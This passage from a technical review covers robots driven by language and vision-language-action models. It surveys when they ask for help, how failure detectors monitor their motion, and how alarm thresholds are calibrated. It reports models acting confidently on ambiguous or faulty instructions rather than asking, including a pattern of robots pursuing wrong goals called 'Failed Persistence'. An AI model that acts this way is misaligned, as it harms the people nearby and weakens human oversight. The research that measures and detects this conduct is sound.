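A designer could calibrate dangerous tasks separately and set a much lower error rate for them. But *k* can't be larger than *N*, so an error rate of ε requires at least 1/ε − 1 calibration cases, which is 19 for 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer cases, the robot must include every option to keep the guarantee, so it asks every time.

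### Fewer unnecessary questions

In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) measured two kinds of error separately, because a robot's help rate doesn't show whether it asked about the right things. A robot overasks if it is uncertain about a clear instruction, and oversteps if it is certain but wrong.

Their method gives the language model worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. The researchers start with 400 tasks for which people have marked the valid options, and have the model explain why those options are valid. For each new instruction, the software finds the three stored tasks with the most similar wording and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model reasons about the new case before it scores the options. The robot can then apply a conformal cut-off, or the model can name the valid options directly.

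The main test had 200 household tasks that emphasized safety, such as choosing between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave. Both conformal methods had a target of 85%.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Overasking, among clear tasks | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
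| Overstepping, when certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Certain choice of an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

KnowNo came within half a point of its target success rate, but it was wrong in more than a third of the cases in which it didn't ask. The success rate combines tasks with and without questions, and a question counts as a success if the list of options contains the right answer. A robot can therefore meet its target by asking often and still be unreliable when it acts alone, with nobody checking. For physical safety, the overstepping rate is more informative than the success rate.

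Liang and colleagues greatly reduced overasking and reduced overstepping. The figures for unsafe actions amount to two, three and one of the 200 tasks, too few to rank the methods. Direct prediction did best on nearly every measure, but it has no guarantee and no setting that a designer can adjust to make the robot more careful.

In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) tested whether conformal methods can tell ambiguous instructions from clear ones. They wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks that differ in one detail. In one pair, the clear version asks for coffee in "a ceramic mug" and the ambiguous version asks for it in "a mug", with a glass mug also available. The robot should ask about preferences like this, but it should usually work out for itself that bread goes in the toaster.

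KnowNo and two other conformal methods did poorly with all four language models, which date from 2024 or earlier. The robot typically either never asked or always asked. Having the model label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" captured the user's intention more often in most cases. Ivanova and colleagues repeated the KnowNo experiment on its original, simpler tasks and got results consistent with the published ones, so the longer instructions and more crowded kitchens probably caused the difficulty. Calibration can't solve this problem, because no cut-off can separate clear instructions from ambiguous ones if the model puts 0.99 on its first choice for both.

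### Teams of robots

A team of five robots with 10 possible actions each has 100,000 joint actions to score. In *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024), the robots choose one after another, each taking the earlier choices into account, which reduces the problem to five questions with 10 options each.

Every robot has its own prediction set, so a supervisor can see which one is unsure. If a set has more than one action, the robots can choose again in a different order. If that hasn't worked after a fixed number of attempts, they ask a person for help. The guarantee covers the team's whole mission but, as with KnowNo, assumes that every robot carries out its actions without error. Wang and colleagues also assume that the locations of all objects are known and don't change, which is easier to arrange in a warehouse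 than in a home.

### Doubt that depends on what the robot sees

The same instruction can be clear in one room and ambiguous in another, so the planner in *SG-CoT* (2026) looks up the relevant objects in a scene graph, a structured record of the surroundings, before it decides whether the instruction has several valid interpretations. It can ask either the user or another robot working on the same task.

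Yuan and colleagues' system for the block-insertion robot applies conformal prediction to the predicted outcomes of movements, so its guarantee no longer assumes that the arm can carry out every plan. The system also handles preferences the user has not stated. Suppose the user says to put the block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and every movement the robot has generated ends in the right-hand hole. A model that only compares these movements with the instruction will be very confident that the right-hand hole is correct.

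Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list the possible intentions, estimate the probability of each one, and score the options separately under each intention. The final confidence in an option *y* is

P(*y*) = Σ P(*y* | intention) × P(intention).

If the model assigns a 20% chance to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" gets a confidence of about 0.2, because no available movement would suit a left-handed user. With a cut-off of 0.15, this option stays in the set and the robot asks.

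When an uncalibrated model chose among movements, the robot did much better on clear instructions but improved less on ambiguous ones. Clarifying questions raised success on the ambiguous instructions by a further 15 percentage points, or three trials in a set of 20. Asking the model to reason step by step before scoring worked badly because it then labeled almost everything ambiguous, and in some tests the robot asked nearly every time.

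Some vague commands can't be reduced to a short list of options. *CLARA* (2026) has an image-and-text model ask targeted questions about such commands before it acts. On their own, the models tended to be overconfident in their interpretations, and asking questions brought the results closer to what users wanted. The researchers evaluated visual results and have not yet extended the system to robots in real environments.

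### Allowing for a mistaken helper

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, drop the assumption that people always know the answer. Their simulated robot arm has just failed, perhaps because the object was heavier than expected or the grip too weak. It can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person, whose replies come from a script. The replies name the right cause 80% of the time, are unhelpful 15% and name a wrong cause 5%.

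A correct repair carries a penalty of 1 unit, a wrong one 11 in total, and a question 3. If *r* is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right, the average penalty is 11 − 10*r* for acting and 6 − 1.5*r* for asking. The penalty for asking depends on *r* because the robot uses its own diagnosis after an unhelpful reply. The robot should ask if *r* is below about 0.59. This threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for a question is 1 unit, and if the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask. KnowNo doesn't adjust in this way, because its cut-off depends on an error target and not on the penalty for a question or a mistake.

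None of the six openly available image-and-text models that the researchers tested behaved like this. How often the models asked didn't follow a fourfold change in the penalty for asking, and their stated confidence didn't predict whether they were right. Some seemed cautious because they often chose "cannot be determined", but that choice sometimes depended on where the option appeared in the list. In three of the six combinations of model and failure type that the researchers checked, moving the option from the end of the list to the beginning cut how often it was chosen from 78–100% of the time to 0–6%.

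Asking still made the models much more accurate. They diagnosed failures from images no better than by always guessing the most common cause, but when they asked, their accuracy rose to between 0.70 and 0.81, close to the helper's 0.80. Sometimes the robot didn't need to ask, because its own sensor data was enough to identify the cause. A simple classifier identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from force measurements, while no image classifier did better than 55%. When Pathak and Krishna gave the models the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause. They recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs, not on the model's confidence.

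### How often current models ask

Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, measured how often general and robot-specific models abstain when they should. They paired 1,250 images from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some instructions name an object that isn't there, fit several objects, or depend on a preference, such as "hand me my favorite drink". Others are impossible or contradictory. The researchers counted both questions and refusals as abstaining, so their results are an upper limit on how often the models asked.

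| Model | All instructions | Several objects fit | Object missing | Unknown preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.0% | 6.0% | 75.2% | 31.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 2.4% | 59.4% | 30.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.8% | 3.8% | 47.7% | 5.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 16.5% | 1.9% | 31.7% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 0.0% | 10.4% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 9.2% | 1.4% | 23.2% | 5.4% |

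When several objects fit the description, as with the two bowls, KnowNo is meant to make the robot ask. In 420 such cases, Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google developed for planning robot actions, abstained only 8 times, and GPT-5.4 never did. The models usually picked one object and went ahead. These figures don't measure danger directly, because a guess is harmless when either of two similar red bowls would do. But they show that a designer can't count on the model to ask when the choice matters.

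More reasoning did not help GPT-5.4 Mini, which abstained on 14.2% of instructions without extended reasoning and on 9.8% at the highest level. The researchers suggest that further reasoning helps a model devise a workaround. In Yuan and colleagues' study, however, reasoning made the robot ask too much, so the effect seems to depend on how the system uses the model.

The prompt mattered far more. The standard prompt included instructions to be "action-oriented" and to describe how to complete the task. When Yeke and colleagues added a rule that permitted abstaining and a few examples, the abstention rate on a subset of 1,000 tasks rose from 18.2% to 93.6% for Gemini Robotics-ER and from 15.4% to 88.6% for GPT-5.4 Mini. A designer can make this change in minutes. But every instruction in the test called for abstaining, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The results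 don't show whether the cautious prompt also makes a robot abstain when the instruction is clear, such as a request for the cup when there is only one on the table.

### Robots that carry on regardless

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and instructions directly into movement. Standard VLAs cannot ask questions, so only a change in movement can show that one has detected a problem. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) examined what eight of these models do in simulation when an instruction rests on a false premise. The researchers altered normal tasks to create 1,413 faulty ones, in which the instruction contradicts itself, names an absent object, describes a false spatial relation or asks for something physically impossible. For example, a robot that has learned to put a bowl on a plate might be told to put an absent object there.

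The models still completed the original task in 22.5% to 77.2% of cases when the instruction was faulty, compared with 78.7% to 99.0% when it was valid. π0.5, the model that most often completed the task despite a faulty instruction, did so in 93.8% of cases where the instruction contradicted itself.

A robot with a low completion rate on faulty tasks may still be attempting them. Hou and colleagues examined cases where a model could do the valid task but failed the faulty version. On average, the gripper still made 59% to 74% of its usual approach to the original target, and the size of its movements fell by only 13% to 37%. The researchers call this "Failed Persistence". The robot pursues the wrong goal and misses, which looks the same as a refusal on a success chart, but its movement could still injure someone with a hand near the target.

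Telling the models to check the premises first did not reliably help. With this instruction, one model, π0-FAST, completed the original task 20.8 percentage points less often in faulty cases, but its success on valid tasks fell by 38.8 points. The extra text seems to have disrupted its behavior generally. None of the eight models improved on all four measures of movement, so a prompt that helps a planner that answers in words may not help a model that outputs only motion.

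## How can a robot detect that its own movement is about to fail?

Ren and colleagues' kitchen robot sometimes planned a task correctly but failed because its arm did not carry out the plan. Asking the user what they meant could not have prevented those failures. To catch such failures, a robot has to monitor its own movement. It computes a failure score, which should be higher when failure looks more likely, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

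### Why a movement has no stated chance of success

Movements tend to go wrong gradually, whereas a planning error is often a single wrong choice. If a gripper drifts 1 mm off course at each of 20 steps, no single step looks wrong, yet the gripper closes 2 cm from the handle. Errors can also compound. If a robot tilts a jug slightly too far, the glass holds more water than it ever did at that point in training, so the robot's next movement may be worse.

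KnowNo could compare the probabilities of five lettered options, but a robot generating a movement has no such list to compare. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ways VLAs produce movement. Some, such as OpenVLA, generate it as a series of tokens, as a language model generates text. Others, such as π0, start from random noise and refine it into a chunk, a short sequence of planned movements.

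The noise-based models don't give the likelihood of the movements they generate, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Token-based models give a probability for each token, but it may not match the chance that the movement will work. A robot can also repeat a habit from training without hesitation. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) describes a simulated robot that grasped a bowl correctly and then put it where the plate had been in training, although the plate was now somewhere else.

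### Disagreement between copies of the model

One indirect sign of trouble is that slightly different versions of the robot's policy, the network that chooses its movements, would do different things. ThriftyDAgger (2021) trained several copies of the policy and treated a state as novel if their outputs differed. It also learned to estimate the chance of finishing the task from each state, and treated a state as risky if that chance was low. The robot asked a person to take control if the state was either novel or risky. The risk estimate matters at familiar but delicate moments, such as lining up a peg with a hole, when the copies may give similar outputs but the robot may still fail.

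Training several copies of a VLA with billions of parameters is expensive, so Lee and Har make copies by adding small random changes to the weights of a single trained model. Four altered copies and the original each predict the next chunk from the same camera image and the same starting noise, and only the original moves the robot. The failure score is

*u* = the average, over *h* and *j*, of Var*ₖ*[*a*(*k*, *h*, *j*)],

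where *a*(*k*, *h*, *j*) is the value that copy *k* predicts for dimension *j* of the movement at future moment *h*. Suppose the five copies would put the gripper 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.0 cm above the table. The variance is 0.004. If they would put it at 10, 14, 7, 12 and 7 cm, the variance is 7.6, which suggests that the training data did not settle what to do here.

Lee and Har tested the score on 6,000 simulated runs in which the objects or surroundings differed from those in training. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC averaged 0.866 but varied widely. When objects had moved, it was 0.961 in one group of tasks and 0.640 in another.

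The method needs access to the model's weights, several predictions for each chunk, and tuning. On a real arm, the researchers chose the size of the random changes using 30 trial runs, 10 of which had failed. Changes three times larger than the best size reduced the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing. Because all the copies come from one model, they can share its mistakes and predict the same wrong movement.

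### The spread of possible movements

A model that starts from random noise can generate many movements for the same image, one for each sample of noise. If the movements differ a lot, the robot may be unsure, or the task may simply have several good solutions. For example, a robot that could move past a mug equally well on the left or the right may generate both movements without being about to fail.

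Römer and colleagues therefore measure entropy instead of variance. They divide the space of possible positions into bins and check how evenly the samples fill them. Suppose five of ten sampled paths pass 10 cm to the left of the mug and five pass 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the samples fill only two bins, so the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the ten paths are spread evenly from 10 cm left to 10 cm right, several of them hit the mug. The variance falls to about 41 cm² even though failure is now more likely, while the entropy rises to ln 10, or 2.30, if each path has its own bin.

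This score misses failures in which the robot generates the same wrong movement every time. It can also be slow to compute. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares several detectors on two VLAs. The detectors that needed 32 samples per prediction could not keep up with the robot, so the researchers ran them on recordings.

Seligmann and colleagues use a sign of indecision that takes less computation because it needs only one sample. A robot usually plans further ahead than it moves before planning again, so each new plan overlaps with the unused end of the last one. The score measures how much the two plans differ where they overlap. For example, it rises if the old plan had the gripper moving left and the new one has it moving right. The system divides the difference by the robot's speed, since being 1 cm off matters more while inserting a plug than while crossing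 the table. This score works well when a failing robot makes fast, jerky movements. Computing it together with a second score, which measures how unfamiliar the situation is, adds about 1 millisecond to the 77 that the VLA π0.5 needs for each prediction.

### Patterns in token probabilities

If a model outputs movements as tokens, a detector can use the token probabilities directly. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) does this with π0-FAST, a token-based variant of π0, and computes four numbers for every token. The first is entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread across the candidate tokens. If three candidates have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.39, and if each has one third, it is 1.10. The second is higher when the chosen token was less probable. The other two are computed from the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities,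 and they estimate how ambiguous the situation is and how much the model lacks relevant knowledge.

A transformer, a type of network that relates the parts of a sequence to one another, takes these numbers as input for all the tokens in a chunk. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether the robot needs help at that step. It has about 300,000 parameters, far fewer than the VLA it monitors.

The researchers compared two ways of training the transformer. In the first, an expert marked every step in the recordings at which the robot's action did not contribute to progress. In the second, they labeled each whole attempt only as a success or a failure, and the transformer had to infer which steps caused a failure. The second kind of label takes much less work to produce and is less subjective.

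The robot, an arm in a toy kitchen, lifted a carrot or an eggplant, put corn in a pot, or put the pot in a sink. It made 160 attempts under familiar conditions and 469 with objects that the researchers had moved, turned or replaced. The results below treat the expert's marks as correct.

| Training labels | Conditions | Accuracy | Needed help and got an alarm | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
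| Every step | Familiar | 88.7% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| Whole attempt | Familiar | 76.2% | 18.5% | 85.3% |
| Every step | Changed | 68.6% | 42.7% | 72.8% |
| Whole attempt | Changed | 59.2% | 9.6% | 70.5% |

A detector trained on step labels was useful under familiar conditions, but when the objects changed, it missed more than half of the steps that needed help. A detector trained on whole attempts raised few alarms, which were usually right, but it missed too many steps that needed help.

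Karli and colleagues also tried raising an alarm whenever a single entropy value for a step crossed a threshold. Under familiar conditions, this method caught 82% of the steps that needed help, but only about a third of its alarms were correct. The transformer caught almost as many with far fewer false alarms, so the pattern of uncertainty across a chunk seems to contain information that is missing from a single value.

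The expert judged each step by whether the robot was making progress, not by whether the movement was dangerous. A step where the gripper hovers harmlessly over the counter therefore counts as needing help, while one where it swings quickly past someone's fingers on the way to the pot counts as fine.

### Unfamiliar situations

Other scores measure how much the robot's current situation differs from situations where it succeeded. The detector compares features, which are numbers the network computes from its camera images, because even a shadow can change the raw images.

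Römer and colleagues use two small networks to measure how unfamiliar a robot's situation is. The first has random weights that never change. They train the second to reproduce the first one's outputs on features from successful runs. The second network matches the first closely on similar features and poorly on others, so a larger gap between their outputs indicates a less familiar situation.

FAIL-Detect, another detector from 2025, learns a transformation that turns random noise into features from successful runs, then applies it in reverse to new features. A familiar feature becomes ordinary noise, while an unfamiliar one ends up far from the center of the noise distribution. VLA-FAIL's second score, the Mahalanobis distance, is simpler. It measures how far a feature is from its average in the training data, relative to how much it normally varies. If a feature averages 5 with a standard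 deviation of 1, a value of 8 gives a squared distance of 9. With a standard deviation of 3, the squared distance is only 1.

None of these three methods needs examples of failure, which is an advantage because collecting them can break things. But unfamiliar situations aren't always dangerous. A new tablecloth may look strange to the network without affecting the grasp. In Lee and Har's simulations, the AUROC of the two-network method ranged from 0.968 in one group of tasks to 0.542 in another. The method still beat every other on their real arm, which had learned to put a green cup in a box and was then tested with a black one. Its AUROC in that test was 0.948, compared with 0.862 for the altered copies. The researchers suggest that unfamiliarity may be more closely linked to failure when a robot has only one task.

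Römer and colleagues built FIPER to avoid alarms about harmless novelty. It raises an alarm only when the situation is unfamiliar and the sampled movements are also scattered. They tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair into place. FIPER caught 91% of failures and raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm, it caught every failure but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. Seligmann and colleagues' detector alerts on either sign, and this is workable because its thresholds are stricter.

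### Learning from past failures

A classifier can learn to recognize failures from recordings of earlier ones. SAFE (2025) trains on a VLA's internal features from both successful and failed runs, with one label for each run. A weakness of this approach is that the classifier gets no examples of failures the robot hasn't had yet, such as crushing objects when it has only ever dropped them.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the VLA's features with those of a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next. The world model receives the recent camera images and the chunk the robot is about to carry out, and predicts the features of the resulting scene. A transformer reads the series of predictions and scores the risk of failure. Using the series helps because the same image can mean different things at different stages. A cup on the table is normal before the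 robot lifts it, but it means the grasp has failed if the robot should be holding it by now.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method, Foresight, with SAFE and FAIL-Detect on the same runs. On simulated tasks of a few hundred steps, all three had an AUROC of about 0.9. On household tasks averaging more than 8,500 steps, Foresight scored 0.76, the better version of SAFE 0.72 and FAIL-Detect 0.54. On real robot arms, Foresight scored from 0.79 to 0.93 depending on the policy, while SAFE's scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.89 across its two versions.

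A detector trained on one policy may not work on another. When Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on runs by π0.5 and tested it on an older policy called ACT, the AUROC was 0.94. When they trained it on ACT and tested it on π0.5, the AUROC was only 0.56. One possible reason is that π0.5 recovers from mistakes. If it has to pick up a toy lion and then a toy banana but misses the lion, it may pick up the banana first and then go back for the lion. ACT usually fails after such a miss, so a detector trained on ACT may classify the detour as a failure. A robot that gets better at recovering could therefore need a new detector.

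World models can also detect failures without training on examples of them. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data center. The researchers trained a world model only on normal runs and had it predict a range of next states. The width of that range is the failure score. This score flagged 95% of failures, mostly dropped cables, and about 12% of normal runs. FAIL-Detect's score flagged 91% of failures and 13% of normal runs.

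These percentages are averages over 32 ways of dividing the normal runs, but each test included only nine failures and seven normal runs. One more missed failure would lower the detection rate by 11 percentage points. The score also rose when the robot started a grasp and abandoned it. These attempts were not failures, but they raised the score because they were rare in the training data. Ward and colleagues warn that a harmless change, such as a different background color, could also raise it.

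### How good are the alarms?

Missed failures and false alarms can be compared across four of the studies, but their robots, tasks and definitions of failure differ too much for a ranking. The figures for Karli and colleagues are for whole attempts rather than steps, and the false-alarm rate is calculated from their published precision and accuracy.

| Study | Robots and tasks | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | First alarm in a failed run |
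|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karli and colleagues, step labels | Real arm, 4 tasks, familiar conditions | 96% | about 40% | around step 6 of 15 |
| Römer and colleagues | 3 simulated and 2 real tasks | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way through |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Real arms, 6 tasks, 2 VLAs | 33–100% | 0–33% | no average time |
| Ward and colleagues | Real two-armed robot, cable handling | 95% | 12% | before the drop in one example |

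VLA-FAIL's performance varied greatly with the task and the model. With a VLA called X-VLA, it caught every failure in a kitchen task and raised false alarms in 14% of successful runs. With π0.5, in a task that required following different spoken or written instructions, it raised no false alarms but caught only a third of the failures. Seligmann and colleagues say it can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores its instruction, because the robot's features look normal and its plans agree with one another. They warn against relying on VLA-FAIL alone for safety around people.

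False alarms would be a bigger problem outside the laboratory. Researchers make failures common in these tests by moving or changing objects, and even in Karli and colleagues' familiar kitchen, about 45% of attempts failed. If a robot at work failed at 5% of its tasks, and its detector matched FIPER's by catching 91% of failures and raising false alarms on 35% of successes, 1,000 tasks would produce about 46 correct alarms and 333 false ones. Only 12% of the alarms would be real, and people who respond to alarms in proportion to how often they are real would ignore most of them.

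A designer can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed failures. With a stricter threshold, FIPER's false alarms fell from 35% to 16% of successful runs, but it caught only 72% of failures, and the average alarm came 47% of the way through a run instead of 30%. Setting such a threshold and keeping it accurate as conditions change is a separate problem.

### Do the alarms come early enough?

An alarm 30% of the way through a run can still come too late to prevent an accident, because the percentage doesn't measure the time left before something goes wrong. A run often counts as failed only because the robot didn't finish within the time limit. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds and the robot knocks over a glass after 10. An alarm at 18 seconds comes 30% of the way through the run, but 8 seconds after the glass fell.

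Measuring the real lead time would require someone to mark the moment of failure in every recording. Seligmann and colleagues chose not to, because this takes substantial work and the choice of moment is arbitrary when a robot can try again. If a gripper misses a block twice and picks it up on the third attempt, neither miss was a failure. This reasoning suits a study of task success, but the relevant moment for physical safety is easier to define because a collision or spill happens at a specific time. These studies instead count unfinished tasks, lack of progress and dropped cables.

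In some examples, the warning came before the failure. In Ward and colleagues' recording, the score rose quickly while the grippers still held the cable, which later fell. In Lee and Har's example, a real arm's score crossed the threshold before the arm failed to put the black cup in the box. Across the failures their method detected on that arm, the alarm came, on average, about halfway through the run. Karli and colleagues observed that their step-trained detector often responded when the gripper began to drift away from an object, before the failure became irreversible. The version trained on whole attempts sometimes responded only after the robot had stopped making progress.

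These warnings suit slow failures, such as a worsening grip or a jug that is drifting away from the glass. Sudden contact is harder, partly because of how the detectors work. To avoid reacting to every flicker, most of them combine several recent readings. VLA-FAIL's plan-consistency score gives each new reading a weight of 10%:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest reading.

If the readings jump from 0 to 1 and stay there, the score takes seven readings to pass 0.5. VLA-FAIL's unfamiliarity score doesn't have this delay, which is one reason for combining the two scores.

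Chunks cause a further delay because Lee and Har's arm carries out all 16 movements in a chunk before it plans again. At 30 movements a second, the rate of its training recordings, a chunk lasts about half a second. If a child reaches for the cup just after a chunk begins, the failure score can't reflect the child's hand until the chunk is over. Protection against that kind of contact has to come from something faster, such as a sensor that stops the arm when it meets resistance.

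### Who answered the alarm?

In most of these studies, nobody stepped in when the detector predicted a failure. Karli and colleagues recorded when their detector would have asked for help, but no person responded, so they could not measure whether help at that moment would have let the robot finish the task. Lee and Har computed all their scores after the runs had ended. Seligmann and colleagues leave to future work a system in which an operator takes over after an alarm.

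A technician more than 7,000 miles away steered Ward and colleagues' robot throughout, including when it dropped the cables. The researchers scored the recordings but did not test whether a warning would have helped the technician hold on to the cable.

ThriftyDAgger, the oldest of these methods, is the exception. In a user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while doing a concentration task, and took control when a robot requested it. Both the people and the robots got more done than with the next-best method. The study measured performance and the burden on the supervisor, and simulated robots cannot injure anyone, so it does not show whether a person who answers such a request can prevent physical harm.

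## What keeps an alarm threshold calibrated once the robot is at work?

A failure detector raises an alarm when its score passes a chosen threshold. Most recent detectors set this threshold with conformal prediction, as KnowNo does. But KnowNo compares five options at one moment, while a moving robot produces new scores throughout a run, and the normal level changes during the task. A score that is normal while the gripper closes on a cup may indicate a problem while the arm crosses an empty table.

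### A threshold that changes during the run

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, let the threshold of their detector, FAIL-Detect, vary over time. *SAFE* (2025) uses the same kind of threshold for VLAs. The designer needs only recordings of successful runs. Zhang and colleagues give the calculation for Foresight. At each moment *t*, they average the scores of the successful runs to get μ(*t*), and estimate how far scores usually stray from that average, σ(*t*). They then find the point at which each run strayed furthest:

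*R* = the largest value, over *t*, of [*s*(*t*) − μ(*t*)] / σ(*t*),

where *s*(*t*) is the run's score. If the designer accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs, *q* is the 95% quantile of the *R* values, and the threshold is

μ(*t*) + *q*σ(*t*).

Suppose the score averages 2 while the arm crosses the table and 5 while the gripper closes, with usual deviations of 0.5 and 1. If *q* is 2.4, the threshold is 2 + 2.4 × 0.5 = 3.2 during the crossing and 5 + 2.4 × 1 = 7.4 during the grasp. A score of 4 raises an alarm during the crossing but not during the grasp. With a fixed threshold high enough to avoid false alarms during normal grasps, a score of 4 would not raise an alarm in either phase.

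Each run contributes one number, its largest deviation, because successive moments are not independent. A score that is high now will probably still be high a tenth of a second later. Ward and colleagues point out that this method requires whole runs to be exchangeable, but not the moments within them. Taking one number per run also prevents false alarms from accumulating. If a designer set a separate 5% threshold at each of 100 independent moments, more than 99% of successful runs would raise at least one false alarm.

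A small calibration set leaves few thresholds to choose from. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs per task and a 5% significance level to set a threshold that stays constant during the run. Since (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, the threshold is the highest score in any of the 19 runs.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few runs. With 20 runs, the corrected rule uses the highest value, which a new successful run exceeds 1 time in 21, or 4.8%. The uncorrected 95% quantile is the second-highest value, which a new successful run exceeds 2 times in 21, or 9.5%. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) use the uncorrected quantile and therefore call their error level approximate.

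### The guarantee covers false alarms only

A threshold calibrated on successful runs limits how often such runs raise an alarm, but not how often the detector misses a failure. At a 5% level, 1,000 runs that would succeed produce at most about 50 false alarms on average. If another 50 runs fail and the detector catches 60% of them, it misses 20. The guarantee would still hold if the detector missed all 50, or if it picked its scores at random.

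*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states this limit and explains that designers accept it because frequent false alarms make a system impractical, and because bounding missed failures requires either recordings of failures or assumptions about what they look like.

The limit can be easy to miss in the usual wording. *SAFE* states that a run whose score leaves the band can be declared a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", which is 95% when α is 5%. An operator could easily misread this as a 95% chance that the alarm is right. In the example, 30 of 80 alarms are right, or 37.5%.

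### Calibrating for missed failures

To limit missed failures, a designer can apply the same ranking argument to failed runs. Suppose the designer has 19 recordings of failures and will accept missing 10% of failures. Since (19 + 1) × 0.10 = 2, the designer sets the threshold at the second-lowest of the 19 peak scores. A new failure's peak then falls below the threshold 2 times in 20. The false-alarm rate depends on the detector's quality and might be 5% or 60%.

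*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) calibrates on a single class in this way to guarantee recall, the share of unsafe cases that the detector flags. A guarantee averaged over all cases would not ensure high recall. If 3% of camera images are unsafe, a detector that calls every image safe is right 97% of the time but misses every unsafe one. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) also calibrates on harmful cases alone. It limits how often a system gives a robot a new instruction in cases where that instruction makes the robot perform worse.

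The alarm also has to come in time. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the mistake. Their detector, VLA-TuG, reads a VLA's internal features. To time each mistake, they used a Gemini model to mark the earliest moment the mistake was apparent in the video, which cost about one cent per failed run.

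The designer sets two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught in time. The method tests many candidate thresholds on recorded successes and failures and keeps those that meet both targets with 90% confidence. If none passes, it returns no threshold, so the designer learns before deployment that the detector isn't good enough.

Podolinsky and colleagues tried this on 14 divisions of a set of simulated tasks. With a false-alarm target of 10%, they could not certify any useful catch rate. With a target of 20%, the highest catch rate they could certify in at least half of the divisions was 35%. The table compares the results at that target with those from two thresholds calibrated on successes alone.

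| Threshold | False alarms, familiar tasks | Caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Caught in time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both targets (7 of 14 divisions certified) | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Successes only, constant | 19.2% | 72.9% | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Successes only, time-varying | 18.0% | 54.4% | 30.7% | 47.0% |

The certified thresholds kept false alarms within the target, and on average did so for new tasks too. But these results leave out the seven divisions that the method could not certify, which were probably harder. The certified thresholds were also stricter than the constant threshold, which caught more failures but raised more false alarms. Certification therefore gives a designer a catch rate to rely on but does not improve the detector. With a certified catch rate of 35%, 65 of 100 failures can still happen without a timely warning.

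With both rates bounded, the designer can also calculate a minimum for the share of alarms that are real. It was 71% in this test, where about 58% of runs failed. For a robot that fails at 5% of its tasks, the same targets guarantee only

(0.05 × 0.35) / (0.05 × 0.35 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 8%.

A shortage of data is another obstacle. Podolinsky and colleagues also recorded 399 runs on a real arm, but after they split these for training and testing, only 12 to 14 successful runs remained for each calibration, too few to certify anything.

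### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that new runs resemble the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. In simulation, they raised a camera by 10 cm during the run, and the original thresholds still worked well. They also gave a real two-armed robot either a crumpled towel to fold with an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it, or a green towel to wipe up a spill when it had trained only with white and gray ones. On the real robot, most detectors did worse with the original thresholds, and some flagged nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones.

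Those successful runs were often slow or jerky, so the researchers suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. An operator would still face an alarm on almost every task. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a household robot would need new recordings for every new towel that affects its scores.

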